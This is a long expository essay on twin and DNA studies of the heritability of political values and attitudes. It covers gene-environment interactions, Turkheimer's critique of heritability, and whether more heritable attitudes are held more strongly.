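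*The Infinitesimal* ran a simulation that began with 20% of the variance from genes and 10% from the shared environment, then added interactions worth 5% each. The twin estimate of heritability rose with each added interaction, but an estimate from one person per family did not. Such interactions could be another reason why twin studies give higher heritabilities than studies of unrelated people's DNA. *Simulated nonlinear genetic and environmental dynamics of complex traits* reaches the same conclusion and notes that this can happen even if the shared environment has no average effect. Families could therefore shape values even when twin studies attribute almost nothing to the shared environment, provided they shape different children in different directions.

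A twin researcher could fairly say that all the differences between siblings in the P and Q example are genetic, because siblings have the same upbringing. The estimate is accurate about those differences, and readers go wrong only if they take it as a measure of how little upbringing matters.

### Political knowledge and party loyalty

Researchers can look for an interaction directly if they measure the environment they suspect. Purcell warns that a heritability of 50% could describe a population in which genes and environment matter equally for everyone, or one in which genes explain everything in one half and nothing in the other. Purcell's model separates such cases by letting genetic effects depend on a measured environment, M:

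genetic variance = (a + bM)²

The term a is the strength of genetic effects at the average level of M, and b is how much that strength changes with each one-unit increase in M. The sum is squared because variance is measured in squared units. If b is zero, there is no interaction. The table shows Purcell's example, in which a is 1, b is .2, and the shared and non-shared environments each contribute a constant variance of 1.

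| M, in standard deviations from the average | Genetic variance | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.16 | .07 |
| −1 | 0.64 | .24 |
| 0 | 1.00 | .33 |
| 1 | 1.44 | .42 |
| 3 | 2.56 | .56 |

The model can also let M change the effects of the shared and non-shared environments. Purcell advises researchers to plot the variances themselves, since heritability can rise merely because environmental variance falls. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, and in simulations with 500 identical and 500 fraternal pairs, the standard method of choosing between models picked the right one between 58% and 78% of the time.

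*Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (Kalmoe and Johnson, 2021) reports the most striking differences among studies of political values. Kalmoe and Johnson used the Minnesota Twin Study to test whether people need to know about politics before their genetic leanings can affect their opinions. Heritability of conservatism was 57% in the whole sample, but 74% among the best-informed fifth and 29% in the less informed half. The contrast was clearest for the Wilson-Patterson index, and they found similar patterns for single items, self-described ideology, and how well people's opinions fit together.

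This fits Hatemi and colleagues' suggestion that genes influence something general, which people then learn to connect with particular policies. If genes specified opinions on particular policies, it would be harder to explain why political knowledge matters so much.

People who know little about politics may answer partly at random, and random error lowers heritability, so error could easily account for part of the difference between 74% and 29%. For error to account for all of it, the index would have to be only about 40% as reliable among the less informed as among the best informed, which is a large gap for an index that adds up many answers. Political knowledge is itself heritable, so the well-informed may differ from other people in their genes as well as in their environment. Nobody can rerun the main analysis exactly, because Johnson died while the paper was under revision and Kalmoe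 could not find the files.

Alford and colleagues found little genetic influence on party loyalty in the Virginia survey of the 1980s. Fazekas and Littvay (2015), in *The Importance of Context in the Genetic Transmission of U.S. Party Identification*, found that it was heritable among Minnesota twins around the 2008 election, and that some of the same genetic differences were associated with ideology. They suggest that party loyalty became more heritable because the parties had moved apart. A conservative from a liberal family could happily stay in the family's party when both parties had liberal and conservative wings, but had a reason to leave once the parties had sorted themselves by ideology.

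Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ideology has a heritability of .60 and that genes affect party loyalty only through ideology. If ideology and party correlate at .4, the heritability of party loyalty is .4² × .60, or about .10. If politicians' behaviour raises the correlation to .7, the heritability of party loyalty triples to about .29, even though no gene's effect on ideology has changed.

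The explanation is plausible, but comparing two surveys can't establish it. The twins came from different samples, and other things besides polarization changed in America over those twenty years.

### Upbringing, class and country

A strict upbringing might suppress the effects of genetic differences, because children have less freedom to act on their inclinations. Purcell cites a 1999 study by Dorret Boomsma and colleagues in which genes seemed to have less influence on disinhibition among people with a religious upbringing. Disinhibition is a personality trait rather than a value, but it is close to some values, such as the pursuit of pleasure.

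Genes do not always matter more where people have more freedom or money. Moore and Shenk cite research by Eric Turkheimer and colleagues in which the heritability of intelligence was almost zero in poor families. *The Infinitesimal* reports the opposite pattern for years of education, with heritability estimated from DNA data at about 21% in the lowest socioeconomic group and 11% in the highest.

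Political scientists also once hoped to find interactions with single genes. In 2010 Jaime Settle and colleagues reported that young Americans with a certain variant of DRD4, a dopamine receptor gene, were more liberal if they had many friends in adolescence. They proposed that the variant makes people seek novelty and that having many friends exposes them to new points of view. This was a candidate-gene study, in which researchers pick a gene because its biology makes it a likely cause and test it in a fairly small sample, here about 2,000 people.

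Most findings of this kind failed to hold up in larger samples, and researchers have largely abandoned the method, so the DRD4 result is now mainly of historical interest. *The Infinitesimal* shows why. If 1,000 variants influence a trait and interactions account for 2% of the variance, researchers would need about five million people for an even chance of detecting a typical variant's interaction. When Hatemi and others later searched the whole genome for variants associated with political ideology, none reached statistical significance.

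Researchers have since turned to polygenic indices, which add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Petrova (2026) describes one such study in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*. The political scientist Rafael Ahlskog compared Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958, using an index that predicts cognitive performance. Each twin inherits a random selection of their parents' variants, so if differences in the index between twins go with differences in their views, the genes are likely to be the cause.

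On average, the index had practically no effect on economic views. But in poorer families, the twin with the higher index tended to be further to the left, in favour of higher taxes and more redistribution, while in affluent families that twin tended to be further to the right. Ahlskog argues that cognitive ability helps people work out which policies benefit their own class. As a check, he looked at social questions such as immigration and criminal justice, where class interest matters less, and found that a higher index went with less conservative views in both rich and poor families.

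This is a real case of crossing reaction norms for a political attitude. Because twins have the same class background, the twin formulas would count the interaction as part of heritability. Yet the effect of these genes depends on what a person stands to gain, and they don't consistently move people to the left or the right. The index captures only a small part of the genetic influence on cognitive performance. Sweden also had unusually strong class politics in those decades, so the pattern may not appear elsewhere.

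Heritability often looks similar across democracies. A 2014 analysis led by Hatemi covered 19 measures of ideology from five democracies. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* gives the analysis's weighted averages as 40% for genes, 18% for the shared environment and 42% for the non-shared environment.

But rich democracies with free media and mass schooling are alike in many ways that could affect heritability, so agreement between their estimates is weak evidence about heritability in a dictatorship or an isolated village. Heritability can also be similar in two groups even when the genes involved differ. *The Infinitesimal* describes a study in which the heritability of body mass index was about the same in younger and older people, but the genetic effects in the two groups correlated at only .56. Conservatism could likewise have a heritability of .40 in two countries even if partly different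 genes were involved in each.

### Interactions that come from the questionnaire

Some interactions between genes and environment exist only on a particular scale. Suppose that people with one genotype score 2 in a poor environment and 4 in a rich one, while people with another score 4 and 8. The genetic difference grows from 2 points in the poor environment to 4 in the rich one, which looks like an interaction. If a researcher takes logarithms of the scores, the difference is the same in both environments and the interaction disappears. For a questionnaire about values, there is rarely a good reason to prefer one scale to the other.

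The wording of a questionnaire can also affect heritability estimates. Inga Schwabe and colleagues point out in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* that more people will say yes to "Do you like peanut butter?" than to "Do you like peanut butter very much?", although both questions measure the same taste. If nearly everyone says yes to most items, total scores bunch together at the top, where the questionnaire can't measure differences between people. Genes or environments may then seem to matter less for people with high scores only because the questions were too easy to agree with.

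Schwabe and colleagues tested how much this affects results for conservatism, using 2,795 identical and 3,280 fraternal twin pairs from the Virginia survey. They kept nine items that distinguished liberals from conservatives. They analysed these once by adding up the answers as usual, and once with a statistical model of how people with a given degree of liberalism answer each item, which corrects for how easy the items are to agree with.

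Heritability was almost the same with the total scores (.42) and the item model (.43), but the interactions between genes and environment differed. With the total scores, the shared environment mattered more for people with a genetic leaning towards conservatism, and the interaction with the non-shared environment was not significant. With the item model, the shared environment mattered more for people with a genetic leaning towards liberalism, while the non-shared environment mattered much more for people with a genetic leaning towards conservatism. Schwabe and colleagues trust the item model but acknowledge that its scale is also arbitrary.

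The same doubt applies to Kalmoe and Johnson's finding, because it concerns the strength of genetic effects, not their direction. Well-informed people may simply use more of the index's range. Kalmoe and Johnson found similar patterns with other measures, which helps, but those measures could share the problem. Ahlskog's result is safer because stretching or compressing a scale can't turn a move to the left into a move to the right.

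## Why nearly everything is heritable and what that leaves unexplained

Heritability differs from one society to another, but it is hardly ever zero. In 1991 Eric Turkheimer and Irving Gottesman called it the first law of behaviour genetics that all psychological traits are heritable. Turkheimer (2016) restates the law in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*: the more closely two people are related, the more alike they tend to be, whatever the trait.

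Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), tested this on virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. They found 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits, from blood pressure to religious belief. On average, heritability was .49 and the effect of shared environment was .17. They grouped the traits into more than 500 kinds, none of which had an average heritability of zero.

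The averages depend somewhat on the method. Identical twins correlated at .64 on average and fraternal twins at .34, and from these the twin formulas give a heritability of .60 and a shared environment of only .04. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference between these figures and the published estimates to how researchers choose their models. Researchers can't estimate both dominance and the shared environment from twin correlations, so they look at the correlations first and then leave one of the two out, which lowers the published heritabilities.

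Social values ranked near the bottom. Identical twins correlated at .49 and fraternal twins at .41, which would mean a heritability of .16 and a shared environment of .33. This calculation is rough because many of the studies that reported the identical-twin correlation did not report the fraternal one. Like-minded parents would also lower the heritability estimate and raise the shared-environment estimate, as they probably did for school prayer. The claim that "everything is heritable" also rests mostly on data from rich Western countries. A third of the studies used American twins, while less than 1% came from Africa and South America combined.

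In *The Heritability of Everything*, Turkheimer (2015) admires the work but wonders whether it was worth doing, since no serious person doubted the result. He puts the heritability of eye conditions at around .7 and that of attitudes at around .3, but sees little meaning in the difference. An optician's measurements are more reliable than a questionnaire's, and more reliable measurement by itself raises the heritability estimate.

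### Opinions about things too new for evolution

Turkheimer (2024) recalls in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* that researchers first studied the obvious subjects, such as intelligence and mental illness, and then moved on to divorce and the amount of television people watch. Both turned out to be just as heritable, even though natural selection can't have produced genes for watching television.

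The Virginia questionnaire has many items of this kind besides busing and nuclear power. Alford and colleagues reported that attitudes toward the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian pressure group founded only seven years before the survey, had a heritability of .40, the third highest of the 28 attitudes. The estimates for astrology and modern art were .39 and .25.

Heritability estimates are similar for attitudes on more recent disputes. In *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings*, Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues (2019) asked 1,987 Norwegian twins about six policies, including accepting more asylum seekers, deporting Roma and cutting foreign aid. The heritability of these attitudes ranged from 20% to 45%.

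People's willingness to take the COVID-19 vaccine is an even clearer case, because nobody could have had the vaccine before 2020. *Nationwide health, socio-economic and genetic predictors of COVID-19 vaccination status in Finland* (2023) used DNA from about 420,000 Finns and Estonians, and found that common genetic variants accounted for 2.6% of the variation in who got vaccinated. That share is tiny, but too large to be explained by chance. Eight places in the genome were each significantly associated with vaccination. At four of them, the variant associated with vaccination was also associated with lower body fat, so these are unlikely to be genes for trusting vaccines.

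Turkheimer explains this by arguing that almost any outcome in life results from a long series of steps, and that genes affect every one. His example is becoming a fan of beach volleyball, which might depend on how tall you are, whether you like crowds, how easily you burn in the sun and who your friends are. Thousands of genes each influence such things slightly. People who share more of these genes will go through more similar steps, so they will more often be alike in whether they become fans, even though none of the genes is specific to volleyball.

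Turkheimer calls this outcome heritability in his 2024 book, *Understanding the Nature–Nurture Debate*. He contrasts it with essence heritability, where a recognisable genetic system corresponds to the trait itself, in a passage Aftab quotes in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, an interview with him. Genetic specification of a value would require something like essence heritability, which a twin study can't distinguish from outcome heritability.

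### Huntington's disease and divorce

Turkheimer had made a similar distinction in 1998 between weak and strong genetic explanation. A weak explanation is only a correlation between genetic differences and differences in a trait, while a strong one traces the trait differences to a specific genetic mechanism.

Huntington's disease has a strong explanation. A mutation in a single gene causes both dementia and jerky, involuntary movements, two symptoms that otherwise have no obvious reason to occur together.

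Divorce is at the other end. Some people are born more likely to divorce than others, but genetics has so far shown nothing more about it. Turkheimer asks us to imagine that researchers found a countable set of genes that acted on the brain in known ways and eventually compelled people to leave their marriages. We would be amazed, and would start to see divorce as more like a disease or a compulsion.

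A strong explanation of respect for authority would be just as startling. It would be real evidence for genetic specification, though not conclusive, because a mutation that destroyed someone's respect for authority might do so by damaging memory. But all the heritabilities of values in the twin literature are weak explanations.

DNA studies have not yet closed the gap. Byrnes quotes figures for polygenic indices from Turkheimer's book. The index for height accounts for 34% of the variation between unrelated people, and for 28% after researchers control for the parents' DNA. For years of education, the same correction cuts the figure from 13% to 3%, because much of what the index picks up is the kind of family a person comes from. Indices for personality and depression account for less than 5% even before correction.

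These figures are lower limits, since an index built from imprecise estimates of thousands of small effects will always miss some of the genetic influence. Byrnes thinks that for personality, most of the missing influence comes from combinations of genes, which an index can't capture because it only adds up single effects. This explanation fits personality better than politics, because attitudes in the Virginia families showed little sign of such combinations.

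Turkheimer doesn't expect larger samples to help. In 2000 he predicted that researchers would find many correlations between genes and complex behaviour, but that these would rarely lead to a theory of how the behaviour develops. In the interview, Aftab raises a milder view, held by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and the philosopher Carl Craver among others, that some traits may lie between Huntington's and divorce, with clusters of identifiable mechanisms but no single genetic essence. Turkheimer finds this plausible but says it has always worked better in theory than in practice.

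Byrnes is more hopeful. Some rare variants make schizophrenia more than ten times as likely, and studying them would probably teach researchers something eventually. Even a vague hint could be useful, such as that the genes for some trait tend to affect dopamine. Nobody has anything comparable for political values.

### Genes that reproduce the pattern of the trait

Researchers hoped to learn more by studying several traits at once. If two traits are correlated because the same genes influence both, genetic data might reveal a structure that the correlations between the traits don't show.

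The method extends the ordinary twin comparison. Suppose that respect for authority and religious devotion correlate at .40 across people, and that each has a heritability of .50. The researcher now correlates one twin's respect for authority with the *other* twin's devotion, and finds .20 for identical twins and .10 for fraternal twins. Then:

genetic covariance = 2(.20 − .10) = .20

genetic correlation = .20 ÷ √(.50 × .50) = .40

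environmental correlation = (.40 − .20) ÷ .50 = .40

The genetic correlation measures how far the genetic influences on the two traits overlap. Here it is .40, the same as the correlation between the environmental influences and the correlation between the traits themselves, which can be calculated without twin data. Genes account for half of the link between the two traits, but the genetic analysis revealed no new pattern.

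Turkheimer and two colleagues named this the phenotypic null hypothesis in 2014. It holds that genetic variation mostly has the same structure as the phenotype (the observable trait) it was supposed to explain.

Personality is the best-documented case. Psychologists have long known that answers to personality questions fall into five clusters, usually called openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Geneticists spent decades looking for a different underlying structure, such as a few genetic systems that each affected several of the five. Turkheimer reports that they found the same five factors whether they analysed the genetic or the environmental variation alone.

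This is hard to reconcile with the view that separate sets of genes specify the five factors. If the structure came from the genes, there would be no reason to expect environmental influences to produce the same one. John Loehlin and Nicholas Martin concluded in 2013 that the structure belongs to the evolved phenotype as a whole. Perhaps brains are built so that any disturbance, genetic or not, changes personality along the same few dimensions.

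The Norwegian twins may be an exception to the phenotypic null hypothesis, which predicts that genetic and environmental correlations will be about the same. Kleppestø and colleagues found that the genetic correlations between the six policy opinions and social dominance orientation, the preference for hierarchy between groups, averaged .51, while the environmental correlations averaged only .08. They interpret this to mean that people inherit coordinated strategies for living with group hierarchies, and that their views on asylum seekers and foreign aid follow from these strategies.

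Measurement error explains some of the contrast, because the model counts it as non-shared environment and errors on different questions are uncorrelated. But to reduce a correlation of .51 to .08, error would have to make up about 84% of the non-shared environment, which seems too much. The model's omission of the shared environment may matter more. In separate analyses of each opinion, the shared environment accounted for 19% of the variation in views on immigration control and on deporting Roma. A model without it will attribute some of that variation to genes.

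So something heritable probably links these opinions. The correlations can't show whether it is a preference for hierarchy. Kleppestø and colleagues also accept that a genetic correlation can include effects that pass through the environment.

### What people can do with a heritability

Robert Plomin and three colleagues viewed the field much more favourably in the 2016 article that Turkheimer was answering. They pointed out that while many famous findings in psychology were failing to replicate, the main results of behaviour genetics had held up repeatedly, starting with the heritability of every psychological trait. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, adds that polygenic scores now let researchers use DNA to predict differences in behaviour from early in life.

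Turkheimer accepts that the results replicate, but thinks they do so because they are so general. The finding that older children do better on tests than younger ones is also highly replicable. When behaviour geneticists tried to be more specific, for example by identifying the genes involved or the most heritable personality traits, their findings did not replicate.

Plomin and colleagues had already answered part of this, writing that it surely matters whether a heritability is 5%, 50% or 95%. Turkheimer replies that psychological traits almost never have heritabilities of 5% or 95%, and that differences within the usual range don't replicate. Estimates for social dominance orientation support him. Its heritability was .08 in the German families, while the estimates for its two components were .37 and .24 in the Norwegian twins. Party identification fits Plomin's argument better, because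 its low heritability in Virginia was a good clue that people got their party from their family, but that figure too seems to have risen by 2008.

Sesardić's point that only research can show how genes affect a particular trait also applies to Turkheimer's pessimism. Turkheimer seems to agree, since he presents his view as a prediction and says the question is still open for traits like extraversion.

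Byrnes avoids much of this dispute by asking what a person wants the heritability estimate for. One use is prediction, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism. For example, someone adopted as a baby can learn about their risk of alcoholism by asking about their biological parents, because their adoptive parents' drinking predicts very little.

A relative's score on a value does not predict yours very well. Suppose the value's heritability is .50, with purely additive genetic effects, no shared environment and random mating. Your score then correlates at .50 with an identical twin's and at .25 with a parent's. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two people with correlation r fall on the same side of the average is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π. Your identical twin would be on your side of the average 67% of the time and your mother 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a stranger.

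The second use is to judge the effects of ordinary parenting. Adoptive siblings often grow up hardly more alike in personality than strangers, despite sharing rules, schools and family arguments. Byrnes infers, with four caveats, that differences between ordinary homes have little effect on what people are like as adults.

The finding that differences in upbringing have little effect on adult outcomes applies only to the kinds of upbringing common in the population studied. Parents who starve a child, or who have a rare gift for teaching, could still have large effects. Upbringing also affects some outcomes, such as religious affiliation and whether a child takes up an obscure hobby they would never have thought of alone. And childhood matters for its own sake, regardless of how it affects the adult.

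The last caveat is that a factor can explain little of the variance and still have a worthwhile effect. If genes account for 50% of the variation in devoutness and the shared environment for 4%, genes explain more than twelve times as much variance, but their effect is only about three and a half times as large. This is because the effect of a one-standard-deviation change is the square root of the share of variance, which is about .7 for genes and .2 for the shared environment. A home one standard deviation more devout than average therefore makes a child a fifth of a standard deviation more devout. That raises the child's chance of ending up more devout than average from 50% to 58%, which many parents would consider worth the effort.

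### Calls to give up the concept

Other critics go much further than Turkheimer. Joseph would throw out the twin method altogether. The political scientist Evan Charney also rejects it, partly because of epigenetics, the study of chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA. If a gene's activity depends on what happens to the cell, we learn less from knowing that two people share that gene.

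Charney also doubts that conservatism is something people could inherit. Diabetes has much the same symptoms everywhere, but a conservative in eighteenth-century Germany and one in America today might not agree on anything.

The second argument, about history, is the better one. Epigenetics may explain why the same gene has different effects in different people, but it gives no reason to expect identical twins to be more alike than fraternal twins if genes don't matter. The historical argument is hard to answer if someone claims that genes specify conservative opinions, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that, among Virginians in 1986, people with similar genes gave similar answers.

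Moore and Shenk want scientists to stop using the word "heritability" for human traits. "Heritable" meant "hereditary" for centuries before a 1937 book on animal breeding gave it a technical meaning, and they think most people still hear it the old way. They compare heritability research to an investigation of house fires. In one neighbourhood, every house with a space heater burned and every house without one survived, so heaters account for 100% of the variation. But the fires also depended on the flammable wood and paint that all the houses shared. Across the river, people use just as many heaters, but none of their houses burn because they are made of aluminium.

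The investigators missed the wood because it didn't vary, which is also why twin researchers miss the genes for having two arms. The finding about the heaters would still be useful to a family in the wooden neighbourhood.

Moore and Shenk argue that we learn little from a heritability estimate because everyone already knows that genes influence every trait. Turkheimer nearly agrees but refuses to be counted among these critics. He finds it remarkable that anyone still denies even weak genetic influence, and writes that his views "must not be cited in their support".

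His reason is that many social scientists behave as if they didn't know it. They find that mothers who speak in complex sentences have children who do well at school, and conclude that the sentences helped, when the children may have inherited whatever makes their mothers articulate. The same mistake is easy to make in research on values. Devout parents tend to have devout children, but because devoutness is heritable, the resemblance alone isn't evidence that the parents taught their children to be devout.

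### What a heritability of .5 rules out

The first law is therefore a substantive claim. Native language is an exception to it, and values could have been another. If children picked up their parents' views on authority as completely as they pick up their grammar, identical twins would be no more alike in those views than fraternal twins.

So if the twin method's assumptions roughly hold, a heritability of .5 for some value means that upbringing and experience would not have produced the same differences between people if everyone had the same genes. It also means that a person's genome doesn't fix where they stand. With no interactions, the standard deviation of scores in a population of clones would still be √.5, or about 71%, of what it is now.

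The estimate fits at least three accounts of what genes do. They might build a brain with a particular value already in it, stronger in some people than in others. They might supply something vaguer, such as a dislike of disorder, that becomes a value only when a society gives it an object. Or they might only influence people through Turkheimer's thousands of paths. Knowing that a value's heritability is .5 rather than .3 doesn't help us choose among these accounts. The vaccine and Moral Majority examples are evidence that the second or third account is enough to make an attitude heritable, so heritability alone is no reason to believe the first.

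## Whether more heritable attitudes are stronger attitudes

Attitudes with a heritability of .5 might be stronger than those with a heritability of .3, even if the difference explains little about where the attitudes come from. The social psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed this in 1993. He predicted that people would answer questions about their more heritable attitudes faster, resist pressure to change them more, and care more whether friends and partners shared them, which are all properties of what psychologists call strong attitudes.

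Tesser's explanation was that a heritable attitude has some biological basis that makes changing it uncomfortable, so people protect it. They might, for example, choose friends who agree with them, which he called niche building. He thought it highly unlikely that specific genes were tied to specific attitudes. *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes* (Schwab, 2014) lists the factors he thought might underlie heritable attitudes instead: the senses, body chemistry, intelligence, temperament and how readily a person learns by conditioning. For instance, someone who gets motion sickness will probably dislike roller coasters, and argument won't stop the ride from making them sick.

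### Tesser's experiments

Tesser took attitudes of known heritability from a study of more than 400 identical and 300 fraternal twin pairs in London, who had answered 60 questions on subjects such as religion, the death penalty and women's roles. The heritabilities ranged from .10 to .63.

He first timed people's answers and found that they responded faster to the more heritable items. He then described strangers' attitudes to participants, who rated each stranger as a possible friend, romantic partner and spouse. The ratings rose with the number of highly heritable attitudes the two had in common. Finally, he gave participants false information about how other people had answered, and the participants moved towards the supposed majority less on the more heritable items.

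Tesser next tested whether agreement on a heritable attitude is rewarding. Tesser and Crelia (1994), in *Attitude Heritability and Attitude Reinforcement*, had 110 people choose among four options on up to 50 trials. Each option always led to the same kind of message, one agreeing or disagreeing with the participant on an item of high or low heritability. If agreement on more heritable attitudes is more rewarding, people should increasingly choose the option that produces it. The results were mixed. Crelia and Tesser (1996), in *Attitude Heritability and Attitude Reinforcement: A Replication*, repeated the experiment with 40 people and items from two conservatism questionnaires, and found more consistent support for the prediction.

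Only one of these experiments looked for the discomfort itself. People who feel they have freely chosen to argue against their own opinion often shift towards the view they argued for. In *Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity*, Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues (1998) asked 34 people to write an essay opposing one of their own attitudes, which was either high or low in heritability. Some were given a lot of choice about writing it and others little. The more heritable attitudes changed less. When they did change, people's hearts beat faster and their skin conducted electricity better. These signs of arousal did not accompany changes in the less heritable attitudes.

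That fits Tesser's mechanism, but the study had only 34 people spread over four conditions. Giving up an opinion that matters to you is probably stressful whatever its origin, so the arousal isn't specific evidence of a biological basis.

### Groups that talk, and students who share a floor

Opinions within a group tend to converge as its members talk. Martin Bourgeois (2002) reasoned that if heritable attitudes resist influence, groups should stay more divided over them. He found this in three sets of data. The London twins, taken as one large group, disagreed more on issues where attitudes were more heritable. Small groups that discussed some of the same issues also kept more of their disagreement on the more heritable ones. In student housing at the end of the school year, the floor students lived on predicted their more heritable attitudes less well than their less heritable ones.

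Schwab repeated the discussion experiment with 96 psychology students in groups of three. Each group spent six minutes on a highly heritable topic, such as the death penalty, abortion, euthanasia or open-door immigration, and six on a less heritable one, such as easy access to birth control or castration for sex crimes. On a seven-point scale, the students' answers moved by an average of .71 points on the highly heritable topics and .91 on the less heritable ones. Schwab calls this difference marginal (p = .08), but that p-value comes from a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test gives about .15.

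The results for whole groups were clearer. Disagreement within groups fell by nearly a third on the less heritable topics but not at all on the heritable ones. This comparison leaves out eight of the 32 groups, five because they already agreed completely on a topic and three because they were outliers.

The bigger weakness is the small number of topics. Schwab's hypothesis is about attitudes, so recruiting more students doesn't make up for testing only a handful of attitudes. Most students have probably heard the arguments about abortion many times and have hardly thought about castration. That difference alone could explain why six minutes of conversation affected their attitudes on one topic more than the other.

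### Thirty attitudes in Canadian twins

Schwab's heritabilities came from *The heritability of attitudes* (2001), in which Olson and colleagues questioned 195 identical and 141 same-sex fraternal twin pairs in Canada about 30 subjects, including political issues, sweets, crossword puzzles and big parties. They grouped the answers into nine factors. Six were significantly heritable, though the non-shared environment explained most of the variation.

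They also measured how strongly the twins held their attitudes and reported "some evidence" that the more heritable ones were stronger. Schwab reports that heritability accounted for 25% of the variance in strength and importance, which corresponds to a correlation of .5. With only 30 attitudes, the 95% confidence interval around that correlation runs from about .17 to .73.

Olson and colleagues also looked for factors that might link genes to attitudes, including personality, physical characteristics and academic achievement. Several of these had genetic influences in common with the attitudes. For example, sociable people tended to like being leaders, and athletic people tended to like athletics. Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions* quotes the researchers as explaining that people with good coordination and strength do better at sport and so come to like it.

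All the experiments depend on sorting attitudes correctly by heritability, but a sample of this size is too small to sort them reliably. If identical twins correlate at .50 and fraternal twins at .25, the twin formula gives a heritability of .50. With Olson's numbers of pairs, that estimate has a standard error of about .19, so the true value could easily be .2 or .8. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook lists Olson's estimates as .50 for the death penalty and .17 for castration, a difference that could well be due to chance.

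The sorting also depends on how the researcher groups the questions. Andrew Gelman's *Making fine distinctions in understanding hereditability of attitudes* (2006) quotes Robin Hanson's summary of the same Canadian study, in which differences over birth control are mostly due to genes and differences over punishment mostly to life experience. Schwab used birth control as a topic of low heritability and the death penalty as one of high heritability. Hanson's summary would reverse both classifications, presumably because he was describing the nine factors while Schwab used the single questions.

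Still, the rankings are partly consistent. Attitudes to the death penalty, euthanasia and organised religion had high heritabilities in both the London and Canadian studies, which were about thirty years apart.

### Weak attitudes and inconsistent answers

Measurement error is a more mundane explanation for Tesser's findings. People who don't care about an issue answer questions about it inconsistently, and this random error lowers heritability estimates. On this view, strong attitudes look more heritable because they are easier to measure, and Tesser was wrong to treat heritability as the cause of their strength.

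Reliability is the share of the variance in people's answers that isn't random error. Both twin correlations shrink in proportion to it, and so does the result:

measured heritability = true heritability × reliability

Suppose that two attitudes both have a true heritability of .50, with no shared environment. People care about the first, and its reliability is .85. They have barely considered the second, and its reliability is .55. Then:

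strong attitude: 2(.425 − .2125) = .425

weak attitude: 2(.275 − .1375) = .275

A researcher who chose the first attitude as a "high heritability" item and the second as a "low heritability" item would be choosing a strong attitude and a weak one. People would answer the first faster, defend it better and care more about whether others agreed with them on it. These results would match Tesser's prediction even though genes matter equally for both attitudes.

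The Virginia survey shows how large the effect can be. Hatemi and colleagues estimated error from the twins who answered twice. For school prayer, error made up .141 of the variance in both sexes. For military drill, which few Americans had probably argued about, it made up .449 among men and .464 among women. Dividing each heritability by the reliability (1 minus the error) estimates the heritability of the lasting part of the attitude.

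| Attitude | Twin formula | Twin formula, corrected | Family model | Family model, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School prayer, women | .40 | .47 | .64 | .75 |
| Military drill, women | .24 | .45 | .41 | .76 |
| School prayer, men | .44 | .51 | .70 | .81 |
| Military drill, men | .42 | .76 | .32 | .57 |

Among women, attitudes to school prayer appear far more heritable than attitudes to military drill before the correction, but the difference vanishes after it under both the family model and the twin formula. Among men, the result depends on the method. Under the family model, school prayer keeps much of its lead after the correction. Under the twin formula, school prayer is barely ahead before the correction, and military drill is well ahead after it.

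Two attitudes are weak evidence, but the family model estimates both heritability and reliability for 26. Hatemi and colleagues observe that "hot-button" issues tend to be the most heritable, as Tesser predicted. If they are right, attitudes that are stable over two years should be more heritable than less stable ones. Across the 26, heritability does correlate with reliability, at .36 for men and .27 for women. After correction, the positive relationship disappears, and the correlations are −.14 and −.21. None of the four correlations is statistically significant, since with 26 attitudes a correlation has to reach about .39.

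Attitudes toward abortion fit Tesser's hypothesis poorly even before correction. They were among the most stable attitudes in the survey, but their heritability in the family model (.43 for men and .39 for women) was only about average.

I wouldn't treat this as a refutation. The correction itself pushes the correlations down somewhat, because overestimating an attitude's error also inflates its corrected heritability. Four of the women's corrected heritabilities are above 1, which is impossible. People can also change their minds over two years, so some of the estimated error is real change. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would separate careless answers from changes of mind much better.

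### What random error can't explain

Random answers alone can't explain some of the experimental results. If they were the only reason for low heritability, students on the same floor should have resembled each other least on the least heritable attitudes, because random answers lower the measured resemblance between neighbours as well as between twins. Bourgeois found the opposite. Random answers also wouldn't make a discussion group converge.

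Schwab's result for individuals is more vulnerable because it counts any change in an answer, and people who answer at random will change their answers a good deal without being persuaded. The students rated ten attitudes but discussed only two, so the other eight could have shown how much answers change without discussion, but Schwab doesn't report that comparison.

So the less heritable attitudes in these studies probably were easier to influence. The rival explanation is consistent with this, because people who hold a view weakly both answer inconsistently and conform to their neighbours. It only has to assume further that they held the view weakly for some reason other than its low heritability, such as never having thought about the issue.

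Schwab suggests a third possibility, that strength raises true heritability. Each time people evaluate something, their dispositions affect how they react, so attitudes they revisit often might come under more genetic influence. This would also fit the finding that conservatism is more heritable among people who know a lot about politics, although unreliable answers could explain that finding too.

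Moral attitudes raise the same problem of direction. Mark Brandt and Geoffrey Wetherell reported in *What Attitudes Are Moral Attitudes?* (2012) that people feel more moral conviction about attitudes that are more heritable. In a review of research on moral conviction, Skitka (2021) describes attitudes held with such conviction as comparatively immune to pressure from peers and authorities, and as psychologically different from attitudes that are merely strong. Luttrell and Togans (2020) also note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that these attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge.

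The attitudes in the Virginia survey with the least retest error include school prayer, abortion, gay rights and the death penalty, which many people regard as matters of right and wrong. If moral conviction makes people answer consistently, it will raise measured heritability wherever the conviction comes from. More heritable attitudes could therefore be stronger even if biology doesn't give them their moral force.

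### Whether the link has held up

Researchers have found the link several times, but the replications are less independent than they look. Before Schwab's experiment, nearly all the work used the London items and heritability estimates, which came from British twins in the early 1970s and may not apply to students in another country decades later. Schwab's new items and estimates are therefore a real advance, even though they cover few topics. The complaint that differences in heritability between traits rarely replicate is especially relevant here, because each experiment relies on such differences.

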